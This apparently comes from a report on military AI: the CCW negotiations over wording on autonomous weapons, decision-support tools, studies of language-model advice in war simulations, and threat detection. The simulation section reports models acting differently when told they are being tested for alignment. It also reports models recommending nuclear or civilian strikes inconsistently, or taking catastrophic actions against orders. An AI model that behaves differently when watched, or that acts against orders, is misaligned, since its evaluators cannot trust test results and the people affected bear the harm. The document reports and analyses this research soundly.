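The 128 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so one objection can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, the convention's Group of Governmental Experts had to draft elements of an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons without settling whether it would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists drafts from November 2024, March 2025 and May 2025.

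The talks cover only autonomous weapons. States discussed wider military uses of AI, including decision-making tools, at a separate three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026. It was an informal exchange, and the United States did not attend, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

Over about eighteen months, four words went in and out of the drafts on autonomous weapons.

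| Text | Predictable | Reliable | Traceable | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 drafts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 18 December 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adopted report, 4 September 2026 | No | No | No | No |

The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dropped the word "predictability" but kept much of its substance. It would prohibit the use of these weapons if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This last measure covers the systems that Wood excluded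 from his defence of opaque weapons.

The December text was weaker on explainability. Its nearest equivalents were testing, training and "understandable human-machine interfaces". An interface can clearly show an operator that the weapon has detected a tank without indicating why it classified the object as one.

In January the chair met online with observers, who include campaign groups and states outside the convention. Participants complained that the text had lost agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). In March, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued that people cannot adequately understand a system's effects unless it is predictable, traceable, reliable and explainable.

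The chair's draft report, circulated on 7 July, restored all four in paragraph 39(c). In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep that paragraph together with paragraph 32, which contained the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats the two paragraphs as a pair that puts the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The pairing makes sense because a user can hardly anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably.

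The last session began on 31 August. On 2 September, according to a speech-recognition transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), delegates argued about how predictable a weapon had to be. Singapore and Australia wanted to restore "adequately" or "sufficiently" before the terms. Britain accepted explainability but was uneasy about "traceable", which some delegates seemed to take as tracing a weapon back to an accountable commander. The British delegate said that engineers use the word for reconstructing a system's data and decision logic, and suggested that the text refer simply to explainability.

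The next morning's draft instead kept traceability and dropped explainability. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that some of them did not think the terms in paragraph 39 were agreed terms of humanitarian law or had a shared interpretation. He had also softened another demand because understanding is difficult to ensure, so states would now have to ensure only that a weapon's capabilities and limitations *can* be understood. A manual that no operator has read might satisfy the new wording but not the old.

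Most delegations that spoke on 3 September were ready to accept the draft, though many regretted losing other passages. Norway called it a "razor-thin landing zone". According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Chile was concerned that explainability no longer appeared with the other three words, and Stop Killer Robots saw no reason to remove it. The United States said it could not accept a separate clause, 38(b), on reviewing modifications to existing weapons. That clause matters for predictability because it could cover retrained networks.

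According to the United Nations, the chair stopped the clock on the evening of 4 September, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and moved the final drafting to another room. The main source for what happened there is a *Washington Post* report based on documents and three people familiar with the discussions. According to IANS's account of that report, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text that day, with the cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The two delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number that many other countries had. Tan adds that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

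The two delegations removed the requirement for weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, according to the *Post*. They also removed a duty to consider ethics and a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch separately reported that references to explainability and traceability had been removed. Explainability had already disappeared from the chair's own draft on the second-to-last day, after objections from delegations he did not name.

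The adopted report kept some of the substance. When in den Bosch presented it the following week, he said that its measures for reducing risk rested on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances (transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The report also still requires human judgement and control. *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, calls the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations, though one that does not fully reflect the progress states had made.

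### The arguments for and against the wording

Supporters mostly argued that the four properties make human control possible. Mexico saw them as the basis for meaningful control and accountability, and Peru considered them key to complying with humanitarian law. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Ukraine's delegate said that any responsible user or commander must want a reliable and predictable weapon, so the clause was "ordinary common sense". Ukraine's view carries some weight because the country is at war and would have to follow the restrictions.

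The American and Russian governments did not answer the *Post*'s questions, and the final bargaining took place in private, so their arguments in open session are the best guide to their reasons. On 3 September the United States said its main concern was legal accuracy. It wanted the text to state legal principles correctly and to make clear when it was describing something else. Its delegate also noted that states belong to different treaties and hold different legal views. On this view, calling for predictable weapons in a list of "musts" risks making good engineering practice look like existing law.

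The same concern would explain why the United States opposed wording in Geneva that resembles its own rules. Tan points out that several provisions of Directive 3000.09 are similar to those deleted from the UN text. A government can change its own directive whenever it likes, as the June memorandum shows, but it has far less control over a text that 127 other states can cite against it.

Russia's objection was more fundamental. According to the United Nations record of the preparatory meeting after the September session, its delegate said that existing humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI and that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions. He argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. If the law already requires attackers to anticipate a weapon's effects, as the ICRC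 also believes, a careful state would lose little by accepting the word "predictable", and it would be harder for other states to claim that they had not known what the law required.

Some delegations that were not hostile to the clause still wanted to know what it meant. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability a weapon would have to meet. Australia said the terms have separate technical meanings, and thought the test was whether a weapon is predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. Britain said "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are widely used technical terms but have no distinct legal meaning.

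This was a good reason to define the words, and on 3 September the University of Nottingham's representative offered definitions on the spot. Reliability would mean the probability that a weapon functions correctly, and predictability would mean reliably anticipating its outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions. Traceability would mean recording and reconstructing inputs, outputs and behaviour, and explainability would mean understanding them. Engineers could work with most of these definitions. But so many states were unlikely to agree on them in a day and a half, and it was quicker to delete the words.

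Definitions would not have specified how predictable a system must be, and neither would the word "adequately". That is less of a problem in a treaty than it seems, because the rule of proportionality also forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a number, and military lawyers apply it to particular attacks. A treaty could work in the same way if it required each state to set its own measurable thresholds and show them to its weapons reviewers. Without that requirement, "adequately predictable" would give an engineer no more to test than NATO's "appropriately understandable" does.

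### The November mandate

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law was enough.

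Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the text then weakened hour by hour. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. During the night the majority gave up the word "protocol" and settled for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed.

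States agreed that the group of experts would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding until the drafting is finished. JURIST reported that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC's disappointment is easier to share, because although delegates can propose all four words again under the new mandate, the consensus rule lets the United States or Russia strike them out again, as they reportedly did in September.

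## Decision support for commanders and planners

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons leave out software that only advises people, even though its advice may determine what they attack. A mistake in the raw intelligence can reach the commander in a tidy list of options, where it is hard to see.

### From raw reports to an order

UC01, the first use case in EDA's annex, concerns a tactical headquarters that faces several threats at once and must choose countermeasures quickly. AI would combine data from sensors on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. It would then pick out the relevant information, evaluate each threat and help assign weapons. EDA lists faster reactions and less work for operators among the opportunities. The risks include unreliability during a mission and a lack of explainability, since operators must understand the system's assessment of the situation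 well enough to decide.

UC01 has no worked example, but a simple one shows where errors can enter. Suppose a headquarters has time to fire one interceptor. Contact A is either a missile that will hit a radar station or a harmless decoy. Contact B is a group of drones approaching a fuel depot. For each contact, the software estimates how much damage the interceptor would prevent on average:

damage prevented = V × h × p

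V is the value the commander has assigned to the threatened site, h is the probability that the contact will hit it, and p is the probability that the interceptor will work.

| Contact | V | h | p | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (missile or decoy) | 10 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| B (drones) | 8 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

The software recommends firing at A. It first treated a missile and a decoy as equally likely, then received two reports, each twice as likely if A was a missile. If the reports are independent, the odds that A is a missile are four to one, a probability of 80%. But suppose one report came from a radar and the other from an allied headquarters relaying what the same radar had seen. There is then only one piece of evidence, the odds are two to one, and h falls to 0.67. Firing at A would prevent about 3.3 units of damage, so the interceptor should go to B.

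An explanation such as "A ranks first because the radar station is valuable and A is probably a missile" would accurately describe the calculation but still hide the error. An officer would need to see where each report came from to catch it. Alternatively, testers could have fed relayed reports into the software during trials and warned its users that it counts them twice. The table traces the recommendation through to the order.

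| Stage | Possible error | Foresight that could catch it | Reasons that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining reports | One sighting counts as two | Trials with relayed reports | The original source of each report |
| Identifying the contact | A decoy passes for a missile | Known error rates for decoys | The features behind the label |
| Evaluating the threat | The site values are out of date | Knowing that values lag behind each change of plan | The values that the software used |
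| Assigning the weapon | The interceptor is not ready | Knowing how often stock records are wrong | The assumed state of each weapon |
| Briefing the commander | The summary omits option B | Tests of what summaries leave out | The full ranking, 4.0 against 3.6 |
| Giving the order | The commander approves without checking | Exercises that include false recommendations | The commander's own stated grounds |

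Some of these stages are much easier to examine than others. Swedish Defence University's *How AI can improve military decision support* describes two targeting tools that Lieutenant Colonel Peter Bovet Emanuel built for his doctorate. One uses a neural network to predict where an enemy has probably placed its radars, given how the terrain affects radio signals. The other uses an optimisation algorithm to select targets when resources are limited, and staff can adjust it to the commander's priorities. An officer can test the optimiser by changing a priority and seeing whether the selection changes sensibly. It is harder to examine how the network reaches a prediction, but the prediction itself is easy to check if a drone can fly over the location.

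### The Swedish planning assistant

Planners usually have more time than the crew of an air-defence post, and much of their work is reading. The Swedish Defence Research Agency adapted a language model to the method Swedish officers use to plan under time pressure, and tested it with 71 participants. According to the trade publication Nordic Defence Sector, the first of two studies took place on a training programme for specialist officers in Halmstad, and the second on an army tactical course in Skövde. The researchers used surveys, observations and focus group interviews.

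The tool was most useful for quickly searching and summarising orders, manuals and regulations. Several participants also liked it as a sounding board for ideas. But they found it difficult to write effective instructions, and the tool handled maps and images poorly, which is a serious weakness in planning a ground operation. The researchers warned that using commercial models puts confidential information at risk.

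Many participants said checking the answers took too long. If checking an answer takes longer than finding it in the manual, officers who check carefully gain nothing from the tool, and those in a hurry will stop checking. The most useful explanation might be a link to the relevant paragraph in the manual, which an officer can read in seconds.

The agency concluded that language models can already support tactical planning, particularly at higher headquarters. The methods suit that modest conclusion because they show what officers thought of the tool and how they used it. To test whether the tool improves plans, researchers would have to give the same problem to officers with and without it, and have judges mark the plans without knowing which were made with it.

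### Asking a language model twice

Staff who ask the same question twice, with the same facts, would like the same advice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models, all now old (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), to advise the American president in a crisis with China over Taiwan. Each model answered an identical prompt 20 times in its own words, and the researchers measured how much each pair of answers differed in meaning.

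On their scale, identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. Swapping words for synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. All five models gave answers that differed by more than rewording could explain. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, one proposed withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and the other proposed spending $200 million to speed up delivery of automated defences.

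Some of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Lowering it made the OpenAI models more consistent. But even at a temperature of zero, their advice changed when the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. Staff officers may word the same question differently, so an army can't ensure consistent advice just by fixing the temperature.

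Newer models have the same problem. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models each question five times, shuffling the multiple-choice options each time. In the crisis scenarios, the options ranged from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. "Nuclear" in the table includes threats as well as use.

| Model | Questions with five matching answers | Questions with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
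|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| **All models** | **43%** | **24%** |

The 43% is less bad than it sounds, because a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every question would produce five matching answers only about 44% of the time. The last column is more worrying. On about a quarter of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. There is no human score for comparison, and experts might also disagree with each other.

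A consistent model is also not necessarily a restrained one. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model, though in only 1.9% of its answers. A commander could therefore predict its advice fairly well and still be right to reject it.

An average can hide this kind of unpredictability. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 with each of three models. In each simulation, one model controlled six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. Five of the listed actions were strikes on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

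| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) |

Gemini averaged 0.90 unlawful strikes per simulation, but 25 of its 30 simulations had none and the other five averaged more than five each. The figures for the other two models also work out at roughly five strikes in each simulation that had any. The models seem to have differed mainly in how many of their simulations included unlawful strikes, and less in the number of strikes in those simulations.

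Expected civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have understated the risk to civilians. Drinkall took the casualty figures from a few historical cases and intended them only for comparing models.

A model's compliance with humanitarian law can also depend on which version is used. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with humanitarian law 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Llama-3.2-3B, small enough to run on a laptop, scored 31%. When the researchers compressed it to save memory, as an army might do to fit a model into a vehicle, its score fell to 7.5%. A crew using the compressed version could have learned very little about its compliance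 from test results for the full model.

Refusals were just as hard to predict. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict but none set in the former Soviet region, although the violence was similar. These scores warrant some caution because three of the nine models also served as the judges, using checklists written by military lawyers.

Li and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering reduced legal violations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites an earlier study of 12 models, including o1 and o3-mini, in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic actions such as launching nuclear strikes in violation of orders. The two studies tested different models on different tasks, so both results may be right, but neither would justify assuming that a model is safe because it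 reasons.

A model may behave differently when it is told that it is being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score was 20.7. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that this was a test of the model's alignment with human values, every model's score fell, and the average dropped to 7.3.

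The sentence also changed which factor most affected the answers. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models, while with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect in 12. An evaluator who studied a model's reasons during an announced test might therefore describe them accurately but be wrong about the reasons for its advice in a real headquarters. The sentence was unusually blunt and the scenarios were abstract, but armies could easily run their tests both with and without such cues.

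### Do explanations improve decisions?

Whether unreliable advice does harm depends partly on how people respond to it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly too reluctant to take its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also varied with how competent the researchers said the adviser was, so a supplier's description of a tool may affect how much people trust it.

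Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be the reason, but say they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets invited volunteered to take part. They also took the survey in May 2025, about two years or more after the public did, when people were much more familiar with chatbots.

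Kahn and colleagues cite work by Lushenko, and by Lushenko and Sparrow, in which some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how armies should use and oversee it. An officer who expresses such caution in a survey may still approve a bad recommendation when tired.

Scholars disagree about whether the crew that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 trusted its Aegis system too much or too little. Kahn and colleagues treat the disaster as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because a machine gave it. In their account, Aegis identified the airliner correctly and the crew overruled it. Wood, by contrast, blamed the disaster partly on overconfidence in Aegis. When a real disaster is this hard to classify, a general instruction to trust software more, or less, is unlikely to help.

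None of these experiments tested explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested them on civilian tasks such as judging whether a review was positive and answering law school admission questions. People did better with an AI of about their own ability than alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

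Trust can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose officers receive 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and rejecting a wrong one always leads to the right decision.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Total accepted | 84 | 92 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 8 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

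With the explanations, the officers approve 16 bad recommendations instead of 12. If these are strikes, four more attacks go wrong and four fewer opportunities are missed. Overall accuracy would not reveal this change, and a survey would probably show that the explanations had increased trust. Experiments on military software should therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in decision-making tasks. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference.

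The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are better than the AI at a task presumably also have a better idea of when to overrule it. The best tool in the Las Vegas trial produced workable plans far more often than people did, so an officer who overrules such a tool may often make matters worse. However, combinations of people and AI did better in tasks that involved creating something, and drafting a plan is partly a creative task.

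An assistant can slow decisions as well as speed them up. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) had ten people protect a simulated site from intruders, attacks and other hazards, with and without a language model. The model suggested the next step within about ten seconds and gave reasons if asked. In the easy version, five threats appeared one after another over ten minutes, while the hard version had 14, some at the same time.

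The assistant's suggestions were credible, but they didn't measurably improve response times or how well people dealt with the threats. Participants used the assistant little and found it distracting. Their ratings of workload, usability and trust were worse with it, especially in the hard version. The participants were ten employees of a defence company with no military experience, too few to rule out a modest benefit, but having to read advice while watching a screen would also affect soldiers. By contrast, Swedish Defence University (2025) described a Swedish-Norwegian planning exercise in which reported mental workload was lower with AI, perhaps because planners can choose when to read.

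### Remedies for over-reliance

One proposal is to show users how uncertain a recommendation is. Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. However, a display can help only if the confidence figures are sound, and the 80% in the interceptor example would have misled anyone who relied on it.

Software could ask a language model the same question five times and show how often the answers agreed. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that inconsistency may be a sign of low confidence. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers were to questions where it also chose a non-nuclear option in at least one of its five runs, so showing all five answers would have alerted users to most of them. Showing them would help much less with a model like Gemini, which tends to repeat the same answer. Nobody seems to have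 tested whether officers would make better decisions if they saw such a tally.

Another proposal is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice, in an experiment with 199 participants. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations alone. Participants who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an army that chose software by user ratings might well reject them.

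The aircraft experiments at West Point and in the nine countries had every participant commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, so they can't show how much committing first helped. Committing first is practical for a planning staff, which could sketch its own course of action before opening the software's, but hardly practical for an officer with ten seconds to assign an interceptor.

Software can also present the case against its own recommendation. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, participants who saw evidence for the AI's top two choices were no more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. But in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found some evidence that a language model that argued against the AI's recommendation helped groups rely on the AI more appropriately. This is worth testing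 on military staffs, who also work in groups, though they may soon learn to ignore a model that always objects.

High accuracy can make over-reliance worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more over-reliance errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. EDA's second use case, UC02, offers a partial solution. In it, operators have come to depend on a network of sensors, some of which then fail. The use case recommends frequent training both with and without the system, under different combinations of failures. This training could also include false recommendations from a system that appears to be working normally, because officers are least likely to notice that kind of failure.

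Individual training may not be enough, though. Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue in *Trust in AI* that trust also depends on command structures and culture. A captain who has learned to question the software will probably stop if the colonel complains about every delay.

### Decision support in recent wars

Armed forces now use decision-support systems in combat, but the public evidence is mostly about speed. Kahn and colleagues, relying on press reporting, write that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. It reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. Before that war, 20 people in a US Army corps had used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000. These figures suggest a large saving in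 time and staff, but they don't measure how many of the targets were correct.

In Gaza, Israel has used the Gospel and Lavender systems to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. Early reports said officers had only seconds to check each target Lavender proposed. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. Slower approvals would help if officers had too little time, but if commanders had accepted a low level of confidence, officers with plenty of time and perfect explanations might have approved the same strikes.

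Ukraine uses systems called Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and recommend actions. The American company Clearview AI has also offered Ukraine facial recognition software, but Wood and colleagues say its reliability remains unclear. They also describe how MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors. Palantir says users can ask questions in plain English to clarify the system's outputs. That is a form of explainability, but the description is Palantir's own. Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny.

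Researchers can test public models on the same events. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested language models on the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict, giving them only the information available at each moment. The models were generally more reliable on economics and logistics than on ambiguous politics involving many actors. A staff might reasonably trust a model more on fuel supplies than on an enemy government's intentions. But the study can't show how Maven performed, because military systems have different data, tools and instructions.

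To judge whether explanations helped in Iran, an outsider would need to know what reasons appeared on the officers' screens, whether those reasons were faithful to how the system produced its recommendations, how long officers spent on them, and how many recommendations they rejected. None of this appears to be public. Even the rejection rate would be ambiguous without knowing how many recommendations were wrong. Officers who rejected two recommendations in every 100 would have caught every error if only those two were wrong, but missed at least 18 if 20 were.

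Armed forces could find out which is closer to the truth by including deliberately false recommendations in exercises, and could publish the totals without revealing any real target.

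## Threat detection and situation awareness

In mine-hunting, coastal surveillance and air defence, software increasingly does the first screening and flags a few contacts among thousands. How much this helps depends on the quality of the software, how rare real threats are, and what the operator sees on the screen.

### Three levels of awareness

In 1988 the engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A sonar operator perceives an echo, understands that it comes from a mine, and projects that a frigate on its present course will pass over the mine in ten minutes. The US National Academies' review *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites 47 studies in which people's situation awareness predicted how well they performed.

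| Level | What a detector can contribute | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Draws attention to one faint echo among thousands | Everything it did not flag |
| Understanding | Gives the contact a label, such as "mine" | Other labels that fit almost as well |
| Projection | Predicts a track or a time of arrival | The assumption that the contact will hold its course |

The gap at the perception level is the hardest to notice, because an unflagged image looks the same whether the seabed is clear or the network has missed a mine. Uncertainty also differs between levels, and the National Academies separate uncertainty about the data from uncertainty about the classification and the forecast. A label such as "mine, 80%" does not show whether the uncertainty comes from a blurred image or from an object that looks like a rock. A blurred image calls for another sonar pass, while a rock-like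 object may call for a diver.

### Finding mines, ships and vehicles

In a sonar image, a mine typically appears as a bright echo with a shadow behind it. A neural network scores each part of the image and draws a box around any part that scores above a threshold. Real mines are scarce, so researchers often paste artificial ones into real images of the seabed. Such networks can beat older classifiers, as in the trial with dummy mines, but in a comparison presented at the Systems Engineering Test & Evaluation Conference (2024), a network gave more false positives than an experienced operator.

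Most merchant ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course through the automatic identification system (AIS). *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) lists five kinds of abnormal behaviour that software can look for in these messages: leaving the usual route, unexpected activity, arriving late in port, coming close to another vessel and entering a forbidden zone. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) points out that examples of abnormal behaviour for software to learn from are rare, since most public AIS records show routine voyages.

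Many systems therefore learn what is normal and flag whatever differs from it. One example is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a ship's track into a few numbers and then reconstructs the track from them. After training on ordinary voyages, it reconstructs ordinary tracks more accurately than unusual ones, so a large error raises an alarm. Whether a track is unusual depends on the ship, because a trawler that circles for hours is probably fishing and a tanker that does so is not. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) found that accounting for a vessel's type and status made alarms more relevant, even when engineers only set a separate alarm threshold for each context.

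Such an alarm contributes to perception but very little to understanding. According to *AIS-LLM* (2025), most of these methods give no meaningful reason why a ship's behaviour is abnormal. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) adds that deep-learning detectors often give little indication whether the cause is satellite-navigation interference, a faulty sensor on the ship or a communication error. An officer would respond to each cause differently.

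Oliva, Tomei and Setola (2026), in *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps*, used measures that an officer could discuss, such as how far a ship in the Baltic strayed from a feasible route and how close it came to undersea cables. Their classifier would rank a randomly chosen abnormal voyage as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal one about 84% of the time. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, so its inputs are easier to understand than the way it combines them.

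*Towards Trustworthy Defense AI* (Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues, 2026) describes Digital Shield, a detector for aerial images trained on a public collection of 26,315 images in 12 classes, including tanks, soldiers and civilian vehicles. It processes 35 frames a second on a powerful graphics card at a ground station. On the test images, 90.7% of its detections were correct, and it found 88.3% of the objects.

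### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a surveillance system examines 10,000 contacts, of which 10 are threats. Its detector catches 95% of the threats and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless contacts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless contacts | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
| **Total** | **209.3** | **9,790.7** | **10,000** |

Only 9.5 of about 209 alarms are real, or 4.5%. In general, if a share p of contacts are threats, and the detector flags a share s of the threats and a share f of the rest, then

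share of alarms that are real = sp / [sp + f(1 − p)]

The detector is still very useful, because the operator can examine 209 contacts instead of 10,000 and will miss only one threat in twenty. But its test report could be badly misleading, because if half the contacts in the trial were threats, 98% of the alarms there would be real. Digital Shield's 90.7% has the same limitation. It comes from images curated for object detection, and the figure should be lower for a drone flying over empty desert.

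For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. Engineers can lower the rate by raising the alarm threshold, but the detector would then miss more threats. Designers usually set thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, which makes most of the alarms false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach.

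An operator who dismissed every alarm in the example without looking would be right more than 95% of the time but would miss every threat. Psychologists call the drift toward dismissing alarms the cry-wolf effect, though it doesn't always occur. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some driving experiments in which more false alarms made people less likely to heed warnings, and others in which they made little difference.

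Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 novices look for artificial mines in sonar images, with and without a detector that drew a box around suspected mines. At one setting, the detector wrongly flagged 12% of the images without a mine and missed 11 of 50 mines. At the other, it wrongly flagged 24% and missed five. The researchers told half the participants which setting was in use and how many false alarms to expect.

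Participants who were told the detector's false-alarm rate trusted it more, and their readiness to report a mine hardly changed between settings. The others reported mines more readily when the detector raised more false alarms. The detector did not make people more accurate. After some practice, they were right 84% of the time without it and 81% or 82% with it. Telling operators the false-alarm rate takes little effort and seems to make their judgement more consistent, but the higher trust was poorly calibrated because the detector brought no gain in accuracy.

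Half the images in the experiment contained a mine, so 79% to 87% of the alarms were real. If only 10 of 10,000 images contained a mine, the setting with fewer false alarms would produce about eight real alarms and 1,200 false ones. The experiment can't show how people would behave after a week of mostly false alarms.

### What an explanation has to add

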